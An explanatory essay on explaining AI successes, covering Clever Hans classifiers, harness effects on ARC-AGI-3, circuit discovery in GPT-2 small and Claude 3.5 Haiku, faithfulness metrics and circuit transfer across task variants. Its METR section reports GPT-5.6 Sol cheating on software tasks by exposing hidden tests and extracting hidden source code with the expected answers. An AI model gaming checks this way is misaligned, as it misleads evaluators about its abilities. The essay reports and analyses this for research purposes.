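# Explaining why an AI system succeeds on a task, and whether the explanation generalises

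## What counts as explaining a success, and what would it mean for the explanation to generalise?

An explanation of an AI system's success is a reason why the system does well on a task. It may describe the computation inside the system, supply evidence that the answers are right, or give a procedure for reproducing the result. Most of these systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers. An automatic training process sets those numbers, so a high test score does not come with a reason for the success. Mechanistic interpretability is the search for such reasons inside the network. Computational complexity theory is the study of how much work it takes to find or check an answer. Both are relevant to whether an explanation generalises, meaning that it still holds for inputs, tasks and networks beyond those already tested.

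An AI system can score well on a task for a bad reason. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs labelled for twenty kinds of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that uses statistics of small image patches. Their average precision on horses, a measure of how reliably a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one, was similar, at 81.60% for the deep network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier. The team then traced individual classifications back to the pixels that had contributed most. These pixels showed the horse and rider for the deep network, but for the Fisher vector classifier they were often part of a copyright tag in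 the bottom left corner.

Two edits confirmed it. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture stopped the older classifier from labelling the picture a horse but hardly changed the deep network's output. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car made the older classifier label it a horse. The photographs came from Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried a watermark, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Neither the organisers nor the users of the collection noticed this for years.

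Researchers call such systems Clever Hans predictors, after a Berlin horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) retells how Hans was exposed. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, and Pfungst (1911) concluded that the horse was picking up cues from the questioner's posture.

Only about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag, so the usual summary, that the classifier recognised horses by the tag, is only partly right. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the classifier's decisions by the pixels that drove them, they found four strategies: a horse with its rider, a tag in an upright picture, a tag in a wide picture, and the wooden hurdles of show jumping. The deep network relied on an irrelevant cue too, having learned to recognise aeroplanes partly from the padding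 that the software added at the image borders. The explanation that it looks at the object was therefore fair for horses but poor for aeroplanes.

An explanation of a success can generalise even when the success does not, because it can let us predict where the success will stop. The classifier stops succeeding when the tag is missing, but the explanation still generalises fairly well, since anyone who knew about the tag could have predicted the mistake with the car.

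Much more capable systems raise the same difficulty. In June 2026 the nonprofit METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on a suite of software tasks. METR reports such results as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR counted cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does, the estimate was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). It rose to 71 hours (13 to 11,400) when those attempts were excluded, and to more than 270 hours when they were counted as successes. METR regards none of these estimates as a robust measurement.

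METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model packed code into its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The three calculations cover the same model behaviour but differ in which reasons for passing a test they count as good, and that judgement changes the result by a factor of more than twenty. Even the lowest figure depends on how much of the cheating METR detected.

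In the other current case, nobody alleges cheating. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A model plays them through a harness, the software that passes it the game state and returns its moves. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported headline scores of 62.7% under a standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down, and 99.9% under a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The two runs used different reasoning-effort settings. When both harnesses used the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. With reasoning effort set to "none", they were 35.2% and 96.7%.

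OpenAI had already found the likely cause in an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew long. Changing both behaviours raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra point the same way. The network is identical under both harnesses, so no description of the network alone can explain the gap. Readers missed this at first. The comparison that spread set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage made this comparison.

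### Three kinds of reason

A *mechanistic account* describes the internal computation by which a network produces its answers. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets four conditions for a valid one. It must concern the network itself and not the system around it, refer to real entities inside the network, give a step-by-step causal chain, and make predictions that could turn out false. The harness effect in ARC-AGI-3 falls outside such an account because the harness is not part of the network, so a mechanistic account can leave much of a system's success unexplained. Nor does a mechanistic account guarantee that the network's answers are right. A complete account of the horse classifier would explain its errors as well as its correct answers.

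A *certificate* is a short piece of evidence that lets a checker confirm a claim quickly. If a system reports that 8,051 is not a prime number, the factors 83 and 97 are a certificate, since anyone can multiply them. Doing so confirms the report but doesn't show how the system arrived at it.

A *replayable strategy* is a recorded sequence of actions or reasoning steps that someone can repeat to reproduce a success. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a network that played the Atari game Pinball far better than people do. It ignored the flippers and nudged the virtual table just gently enough to avoid the tilt penalty, so that the ball passed back and forth over a scoring switch endlessly. Anyone could repeat that in the same program, but a real pinball machine would probably tilt after a few strong shoves, and the strategy would stop working if an update to the game limited nudging. Winning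 moves in ARC-AGI-3 can also be replayed because its games are deterministic. The same list of moves should win again from the same starting position, but it would be of little use in a different game.

### How far a reason reaches

The *scope* of an explanation is the set of inputs, task variants or models for which someone claims it holds. An *instance* is one input or problem from a task. A *task variant* keeps the rule that links input to output but changes the wording, length or domain. The horse classifier can illustrate five scopes, and existing evidence already refutes the explanation at some of them.

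| Scope | A claim about the tag | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | This photograph came out as "horse" because of its tag | The verdict stays the same once somebody cuts the tag out |
| A sample of instances | The tag drives the verdict on the tagged test photographs | Most of those verdicts survive the cut |
| All inputs of one model | Any picture with such a tag comes out as "horse" | A single tagged picture that does not |
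| Task variants and other tasks | The classifier relies on tags for other objects too | For boats it relied on the water |
| Other trained models | Any classifier trained on such photographs learns the tag | The deep network ignored it |

The table runs roughly from modest to ambitious, but a claim can hold in a lower row and fail in a higher one. For example, ten separately trained networks might all use the same method on a thousand test sentences, but each might stop using it on some unusual input that nobody tested.

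Ayonrinde and Jaburi make "generalises" precise. Let E be an explanation, x_T the observations used to build it, and x_I observations that were not available at the time. The accuracy of E is the probability P(x_T | E), which measures how strongly the explanation leads one to expect the old data. Its fruitfulness is P(x_I | E), the same quantity for the new data. An explanation with high accuracy and low fruitfulness has merely been fitted to its examples. The definition does not specify where the new data should come from, so the table lists possible sources.

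To ask whether an explanation generalises to other instances of a task or to other models, researchers first have to say what would count as the same mechanism. That is unclear in both cases. People decide which instances belong to one task, and a network may divide them differently. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that the field still lacks a principled way to tell which sentence templates engage the same mechanism. Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that there is no intrinsic reason for the part with the same number to do the same job in two networks, even if they share a design and training data.

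### Weights, activations, circuits and patching

A network's *weights* are the numbers learned during training, and they stay fixed once training ends. Its *activations* are the intermediate values it computes from an input, layer by layer, so they vary with the input. A mechanistic account has to describe how the weights act on the activations to produce the answer.

Such an account usually concerns a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. The components are typically attention heads, which move information between word positions, and the connections carry one component's output to another. In a standard test case, a language model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

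*Patching* means replacing some of a network's activations to see what the output depends on. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, takes the replacements from a second input, called the counterfactual, such as the same sentence with the names changed. The experimenter runs the network on the counterfactual, stores the activations, and inserts some of them into the run on the original sentence. If the answer changes, it depended on the activations that were replaced. To test a circuit, the experimenter patches everything *outside* it. If the circuit produces the answer, the answer should barely change.

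*Faithfulness* puts a number on this. The network gives every possible next word a score, and the usual measure is the score of the right answer minus the score of the answer that would be right for the counterfactual. Take that difference for the full model, for the circuit with everything else patched, and for the "empty circuit", in which every component is patched. Then:

faithfulness = (circuit score − empty-circuit score) / (full-model score − empty-circuit score)

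Suppose the full model scores 4.0, the empty circuit 0.5 and the circuit 3.3. Faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the difference in score between the empty circuit and the full model. This does not imply that the circuit gets 80% of the answers right. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) note in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that faithfulness can be above 1 when the circuit outscores the full model and below 0 when it does worse than the empty circuit. They describe 0.8 as the usual target when researchers search for a circuit.

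How strongly a score of 0.8 supports an explanation depends on measurement choices that the score doesn't show. The choice of counterfactual partly defines the task. Mueller and colleagues observe that if the counterfactual swaps in a random name, the circuit only has to rank the right name above a random one, which is a different task from producing the right name. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable-looking changes in method often led to significantly different scores. The score is also an average over a sample, so by itself it supports claims only about inputs like those in the sample.

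Patching also doesn't show what a component does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate causal relevance (changing a part changes the behaviour) from causal role (the operation the part performs). As a warning, they cite a finding from neuroscience that briefly silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts singing at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Similarly, when an experimenter disables attention heads in a network, later components can partly compensate, by amounts that vary with the input.

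Stronger evidence for an explanation does not necessarily make it apply to more cases. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If activations in one layer only predict refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is readable from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may claim an effect under the tested conditions, but not against new ways of getting round the refusal. The most demanding question is whether a given change would have made the model refuse a particular harmful prompt that it answered. A positive answer applies only to that run, and extending it to other inputs also requires a model of how the chatbot's parts depend on one another.

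### Certificates, verifiers and the classes P, NP and coNP

A *verifier* is a procedure that checks a certificate or proof and accepts or rejects it. It is *sound* if it accepts false claims with at most a small probability. For example, multiplying two proposed factors, each greater than 1, is a sound way to check that a number is not prime, because no two such factors multiply to a prime.

METR's hidden tests are also a verifier, and the trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol shows that what a pass is evidence for depends on the exact claim. Suppose the model copies the expected answer out of the hidden source code. The output is correct and should pass, but the pass is poor evidence that the model can do work that takes a person eleven hours.

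Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by how much work they take as the input grows. A procedure counts as quick if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube.

- **P** contains the questions that a computer can solve quickly. "Is there a route from this town to that one?" is in P, because a program can spread outwards from the first town and see whether it arrives.
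- **NP** contains the questions where a certificate lets a verifier confirm a "yes" quickly. "Is there a tour that visits every town exactly once?" is in NP. Finding such a tour may take very long, but anyone who has one can show it, and checking it against the map is easy.
- **coNP** contains the questions where a certificate lets a verifier confirm a "no" quickly. "Is it true that no such tour exists?" is in coNP, since a single tour proves the answer to be "no".

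Every question in P is also in NP and coNP, because a verifier can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. Whether P equals NP and whether NP equals coNP are open problems, but most complexity theorists expect that neither equality holds. If NP and coNP differ, some true statements of the form "no such tour exists" have no short proof that a verifier could check quickly.

The claim that a network answers correctly on *every* input of a given length has the same structure. One wrong answer refutes it, and confirming the error is quick when right answers are quick to check, but no single correct answer can prove it. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible 100-bit inputs, far too many to try, and hardness results for neural networks suggest that in general no shortcut covers them all. A particular network may still have a short proof of correctness if its structure allows one argument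 to cover very many inputs at once.

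## How is a mechanistic account of a task found and tested?

Researchers look for structure of that kind by taking a network apart and working out what its pieces do. The best-known attempt on a language model is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which explained how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and has 124 million weights and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. It is tiny by current standards, but later work still uses the paper's circuit as a reference case.

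### The circuit for indirect object identification

In the sentence about Mary and John, "Mary" is the indirect object and "John", named twice, is the subject. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, and the average difference in score was 3.56. It gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, so the success they set out to explain was choosing the right name over the other name, not over every other word.

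They propose that the network finds the names so far, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining one. To find the heads responsible, they worked backwards from the output using *path patching*, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes to later components. This separates a head's direct effect from effects that pass through other heads. The replacement activations came from running the network on the same template with three unrelated names, which removes the information needed to solve the task. They judged a route important if patching it sharply reduced the score difference.

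The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. A head is said to "attend" to the word positions it reads from most heavily.

| Group of heads | What it passes on in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Information about the first "John", copied to the word after it |
| Induction heads | The position of the first "John", found with the help of the previous-token heads |
| Duplicate-token heads | The same position, found by matching the second "John" to the first |
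| S-inhibition heads | A signal that turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | "Mary", copied to the output |
| Negative name movers | The name they attend to, with a minus sign, which lowers its score |
| Backup name movers | Normally little, but a name when the name movers are off |

Separate experiments support the entries. On average, the name movers place 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. When Wang and colleagues simulated each name mover attending to a single name, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers are harder to explain, and the team only speculates that these heads keep the network from being overconfident when it is wrong.

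To test what the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on, the team replaced their outputs with outputs from sentences with different position information. This caused at least 88% of the fall in score difference that patching the S-inhibition heads caused. Changing the repeated name but not its position caused less than 8% of that fall. These heads therefore mostly pass on where the repeated name first occurred, not which name it was.

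Wang and colleagues were surprised to find the backup name movers. When they knocked out all the name movers, the score difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The team suspects that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favours spare capacity.

They then tested the whole circuit in three ways. For *faithfulness*, they replaced every head outside the circuit with its average activation over sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit's score difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance. (This figure doesn't subtract an empty-circuit score, so it is not on quite the same scale as the formula given earlier.)

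*Completeness* means that the circuit includes everything the model uses. If a model contains two identical mechanisms and either one is enough, a circuit with just one of them would be perfectly faithful but incomplete. To test for completeness, researchers remove the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model and compare what remains. The gap was small when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole groups of heads. But when they searched for the set with the largest gap, adding one head at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the entire original score difference. These sets usually mixed heads from several groups, and the team had no interpretation for them.

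*Minimality* means that every head in the circuit is needed. To test this, the team looked, for each head, for a set of other heads to remove so that removing this head as well would change the score difference. They found such a set for every head, and the change was always at least 1% of the original score difference. This threshold is low, and some heads only just exceeded it.

A simpler circuit without the negative and backup name movers was just as faithful, with a gap of 0.1. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads showed that it was less complete than the full circuit, but the two were about equally incomplete under the worst-case search. Faithfulness alone would have given no reason to look for the missing heads.

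The account also led to a successful prediction. If the network identifies the subject by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. Adding a sentence that mentioned Mary again raised the rate at which GPT-2 small ranked "John" above "Mary" from 0.7% to 23.4%, whereas an extra mention of John lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit. Their account also leaves out the MLP layers, which process each word position separately, even though knocking out all of them after the first layer destroyed the network's ability to do the task.

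### Attribution graphs in larger models

Whole attention heads are a coarse unit for larger models, and single neurons are not much better because most respond to several unrelated things. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that uses smaller, more interpretable units. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024.

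The researchers first train a *replacement model*, which imitates the network's MLP layers with a large set of units called *features*. Few features are active at once, and a person can often label one by reading the texts that activate it. For Haiku there were up to 30 million. For a single prompt, the researchers then hold the attention patterns fixed and add a correction for whatever the features fail to reproduce, so that the output matches the original exactly. With these parts fixed, the direct influence of feature s on a later feature t is a simple product:

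influence of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

Drawing these influences as arrows gives an *attribution graph* for that prompt. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so software removes the least influential parts and researchers group related features by hand.

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph shows two main calculations running in parallel. One estimates the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other uses only the final digits, with what amounts to a memorised table in which 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Combining "near 92" with "ends in 5" gives 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school (add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens), which does not appear in the graph. The researchers think the model learned to describe arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training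 text, and learned to do arithmetic separately. A model's own description of its method is therefore weak evidence about its mechanism, even when the answer is right and the described method is valid.

The graph is only a hypothesis about the original network, because it describes the replacement model. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activation of chosen features inside Haiku. Reversing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which makes sense if the network now adds 9 and 9 as the final digits but still gets the rough size right. By the same logic, reversing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. The experiments support the split between size and final digit, but not every detail of how the two combine.

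Better evidence came from texts with no obvious connection to arithmetic. The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year 1995. This fits the model adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in the feature for "9 plus 9", the predicted year became 1998. An account limited to sums written with a plus sign would have given no reason to try this experiment.

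These examples are selected successes, and Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs capture only a small part of the mechanism. On prompts chosen to exclude easy cases, the best replacement model for a smaller, 18-layer network predicted the same next token as that network about half the time. Ameisen and colleagues also compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the real network. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good enough for generating hypotheses, but discrepancies grew quickly over successive layers.

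Fixing the attention patterns also means that the graph cannot explain how they arise. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but it does not show how the network determined that 1945 was correct, because that step depends on the attention patterns. Later versions of the graphs partly address this.

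### What 2026 work has added

Researchers also still look for circuits across whole datasets, now mostly with automatic methods. According to Rai and colleagues, the software estimates how much each connection contributes to each example, averages the estimates, and keeps the smallest set of top-ranked connections that reaches the target faithfulness. Averaging assumes that the model uses the same mechanism on every example.

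To see what happens when that is false, Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on boxes. The circuit for boxes scored only 0.12 on addition. Yet a single circuit found from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, and it consisted almost entirely of connections from the two separate circuits. Nothing in those scores would reveal that it combined two mechanisms. Their remedy is to group examples with similar patterns of contribution first and then look for a circuit in each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, since similar patterns need not mean the same mechanism. (Whether a circuit found on one version of a task carries over to another is a further question.)

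The size of a circuit also depends on how faithful it is required to be. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared circuits for the Mary-and-John task in an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, which had been trained to withstand deliberately misleading inputs. Both circuits needed 1,000 connections to reach 85% faithfulness. To reach 95%, the ordinary network's circuit needed 16,000 connections and the adversarially trained network's needed 2,000. Measuring only at 85% would therefore have made the two mechanisms look equally simple.

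Researchers now also use AI agents to interpret models. The Mary-and-John circuit provides an expected answer to check the agents' work against, but it is probably too well known by now to be a good test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes a description of the circuit by GPT-5 that includes the name movers, the S-inhibition heads and the induction heads, though it wrongly credits the work to Anthropic rather than to Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. An agent that can recall this much could appear to discover the circuit without learning anything from its experiments.

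*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also uses the task, and reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small, far below the 99.3% reported in 2022. The drop is probably due to stricter scoring. In 2022 the right name only had to score higher than the other name, while the newer study counts an answer as correct only if the right name is the next word. An explanation of how the network chooses between two names doesn't necessarily explain how it outputs a name at all.

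### Several accounts can pass the same tests

A toy example shows why a perfect score does not single out one account. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider a small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It has six components, and it combines their values by XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 when an odd number of the values are 1 and 0 otherwise:

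| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ each |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ each |
| v₆ | x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0 |

Any value XORed with itself gives 0, so v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅. The network's output is simply x₂. But at least three smaller circuits give the same output on every input:

- v₁ alone gives x₂.
- v₂ ⊕ v₄ = x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂.
- v₁ ⊕ v₂ ⊕ v₃ = x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁ = x₂.

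The circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} share no components and describe different calculations. {v₁} copies an input, while {v₂, v₄} combines the inputs and then undoes the combination.

Hadad and colleagues use the example to separate different meanings of "minimal". The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} stops working if anyone removes a single component, but it still works if v₂ and v₃ go together. No part of {v₂, v₄} can go at all, yet it is not the smallest circuit, because {v₁} is smaller. The distinction matters for automatic search. Suppose a program starts from the whole network and deletes one component at a time for as long as the output stays correct. It can delete v₆, but deleting any of the other five then changes the output, so the program stops with a circuit of five components when one would do. (The paper's main subject is circuits with proofs that they match the network over a whole range of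 inputs.)

The three tests that Wang and colleagues used do not single out one of the three circuits here either. All three are perfectly faithful. They are also perfectly complete, since removing the same components from a circuit and from the full network changes both outputs in the same way. Each is minimal, because removing any one of its components changes its output on some input. Better measurement would not help, because the example has no measurement error.

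In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two inputs. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. Many circuits reproduced its behaviour without error, and there were often several ways to interpret what the neurons in a single circuit computed.

Méloux and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. The test is to change an intermediate value in the algorithm, make the matching change to the network's activations, and see whether both give the same output. They tried only two candidate algorithms, and both passed perfectly, each in more than one place in the network. They count two accounts as incompatible if both aim to explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification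 but give different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different places. By that standard, the network had many incompatible accounts.

Nobody can exhaustively check a large language model, so it is unclear how many rival accounts a typical circuit has. A circuit in a large network might have fewer, because a complicated task rules out more algorithms. But a large network also has much more room for redundancy, and even GPT-2 small has some, in its backup name movers.

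Researchers can also patch in different ways. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six choices: how finely to divide the network, whether to patch components, connections or whole paths, what values to insert, at which word positions, whether to destroy the right answer or restore it, and whether to patch the circuit or everything else. Seven earlier studies each used a different combination of these choices. The Mary-and-John circuit consists of connections, but Wang and colleagues tested it by patching whole heads, which leaves more routes open than the circuit includes.

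The values inserted during patching, like the choice of counterfactual, change what the circuit has to do. Patching with averages over similar sentences preserves what those sentences share, such as the fact that a name comes next. Patching with zeros also removes this shared information, so the circuit has to supply it. A circuit can therefore pass one test and fail the other, and both results can be correct.

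A further problem arises when researchers match an algorithm's intermediate values to a network's activations using a *map*, a rule that turns activations into values such as "the sum ends in 5". In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. Roughly, if the activations still contain full information about the input, a powerful enough map can do the calculation itself. Such a map could find a carried 1 in Haiku's activations even if Haiku never used one.

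### Restricting the map and comparing accounts

Most interpretability studies answer this objection by allowing only linear maps, which read off a value as a weighted sum of activations. A linear map can do little computation of its own, so a match is better evidence about the network. The justification for this restriction is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store concepts in a form that weighted sums can read. If a network stores something in another way, a linear map may miss a real mechanism. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map can be once the linear restriction is dropped. The restriction answers the objection, but it makes every account that uses it depend on an assumption about how networks store information, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

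Méloux and colleagues suggest that an account may not always need to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or change a network's behaviour can use any account that lets them do so reliably. That seems right for many practical purposes, but the account should then be judged on the predictions and changes that matter. A faithfulness score on the original examples covers few of these.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose choosing between rival accounts by their *explanatory virtues*, properties that philosophers of science regard as signs that an explanation is true. As an example of such rival accounts, they cite two published studies of the same algorithmic task, from 2023 and 2024, that gave seemingly valid but conflicting explanations of the same model.

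Accuracy and fruitfulness, the fit to old and new data, are two of the virtues. Another is unification, which favours an account that connects observations that would otherwise seem unrelated. The journal citation is a good example, because the same account covers both a sum and a date. Simplicity also counts, but it has several measures that can disagree, such as the number of parts an explanation mentions and the length of its description. An explanation is *hard to vary* if no small edit to it gives a higher value of

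log P(x_T | E) − k(E)

where P(x_T | E) is the accuracy, as before, and k(E) measures the explanation's complexity. An exception added to rescue a failed explanation improves the fit but also adds complexity, so it has to explain enough to be worth the cost.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations. They find that current methods often neglect simplicity and unification. They see promise in compact proofs, which use an account of the model's mechanism to prove a bound on its performance.

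The virtues can conflict, and the framework has no fixed rule for weighing them. In the toy XOR network, simplicity favours {v₁}, but that account implies that v₄ is irrelevant, and deleting v₄ from the full network changes the output from x₂ to x₁. The circuit {v₂, v₄} correctly predicts the effect of that deletion but wrongly implies that v₁ is irrelevant. The five-component circuit, v₁ to v₅, is the longest of the four and the only one that correctly predicts the result of every possible deletion. Someone who only wants to know what the network computes can reasonably prefer {v₁}, but planning changes to the network requires the longer account.

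## Does the account still hold on other inputs and other versions of the task?

Wang and colleagues found the Mary-and-John circuit on sentences from 15 templates. The network might solve the problem in another way when "Person X" and "Person Y" replace the two names, even though a person would see the same problem. Researchers can check this by finding a circuit on one version of a task and measuring its faithfulness on another.

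### One task in several versions

Rai and colleagues did this for 32 variants of four tasks: the Mary-and-John task, addition, entity binding and sequence completion. In entity binding, the model reads a list such as "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and says what one of the boxes contains. In sequence completion, it continues a repeating list of names. Each variant changed the difficulty, the wording or the kind of label, for example by adding a third person, phrasing an addition as "the sum of 20 and 40", or naming boxes by colour. They used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and left out tasks that a model could not do reasonably well.

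They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of the model's connections, and tested the result on 200 other prompts. To see whether the circuit for variant i also explains variant j, they compared it with the circuit made for j:

shortfall from i to j = (faithfulness of j's circuit on j) − (faithfulness of i's circuit on j)

A transfer counted as a failure if the shortfall was larger than chance variation in the test prompts could explain. There were 136 pairs of variants to compare across the three models.

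| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred both ways. The most striking one-way case was in Qwen, with lists of eight boxes. On questions about the eighth item, the circuit found for that position had a faithfulness of 0.93, while the circuit found for the first position scored only 0.27. (The paper's text gives the first-position circuit's score on first-item questions as 0.93, but its full table gives 0.80.) The eighth position's circuit transferred to questions about the first item without loss, scoring 1.22.

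Rai and colleagues suggest that when transfer is one-way, either one mechanism may include the other, or the two may be distinct and share some parts. In the table, Qwen's circuit for the first position scored between 0.68 and 0.89 on each of the first seven positions and dropped sharply only on the last, so the model may treat the final item in a list partly as a special case.

The seven pairs that failed both ways are better evidence of separate mechanisms. Three compare the last position in the list with an earlier one. Three others come from replacing names with letters in the Mary-and-John task, which broke the transfer in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on letters, where the letters' own circuit scored 0.83. On names, the circuit for letters scored 0.60 and the names' own circuit scored 0.73. A slower method that patches each connection directly,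 instead of estimating its effect, gave the same split. The last pair, in Llama, compares sentences with three people to sentences with an extra clause about one of them.

However, the table counts small and large failures alike. The allowance for chance was as low as 0.013 for some variants and as high as 0.219 for others. Two addition pairs count as one-way even though no addition circuit fell short of another by more than 0.03. In Qwen, the eighth position's circuit counts as failing on the fourth with a score of 0.92 against 0.98. Someone who needs only a rough account of addition could ignore such gaps, but a fall to 0.27 is too large to ignore.

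High scores on every variant would not prove that the model uses one mechanism either. As described earlier, a circuit found on a mixture of addition and box problems scored well on both, although neither task's own circuit explained the other task. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% belonged to both separate circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the box circuit, and 2% to neither. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found for sequence completion alone scored −0.47 on the Mary-and-John task, but one found on an even mixture of the two tasks scored 0.63 on each. This does not happen with every method. When Rai and colleagues estimated the connections' effects more crudely, the mixed circuit for addition and boxes scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on boxes.

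Their remedy was to group the examples by which connections matter before looking for circuits. It worked best where the difference between the variants was clearest. For all seven pairs that failed both ways, it put most examples of the two variants into different groups without using their labels. In four of the seven, the circuits for the groups then explained clearly different variants. For the other 129 pairs, the results were not consistently more structured than those from random groups.

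### When different circuits are one mechanism

So far, the evidence for different mechanisms has been poor transfer. Many studies infer different mechanisms from weaker evidence, that two circuits consist of different connections. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this inference by changing only how common the words in the prompt were. The model saw five random words followed by a target word, then ten other words, then the first five again, and had to produce the target. The same rule solves the task for rare and common words.

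The study used five Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. It found circuits by deleting a model's connections one after another as long as the output barely changed. Each model was tested on four bands of word frequency and a mixed control condition, with three samples of prompts for each, which gave 75 circuits in total.

In the largest model, most of the difference that made circuits from different frequency bands look specialised came from running the search again on a fresh sample. Two circuits from different bands had on average 37% of their combined connections in common, while two from the same band had only 39% in common.

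To see whether the remaining difference mattered, the team took the connections that all five conditions shared and added those that appeared in one condition only. If the added connections did something special for rare words, they should help mainly with rare words. The measure was

transfer efficiency = (average gain in accuracy on the other conditions) / (gain on the condition they came from)

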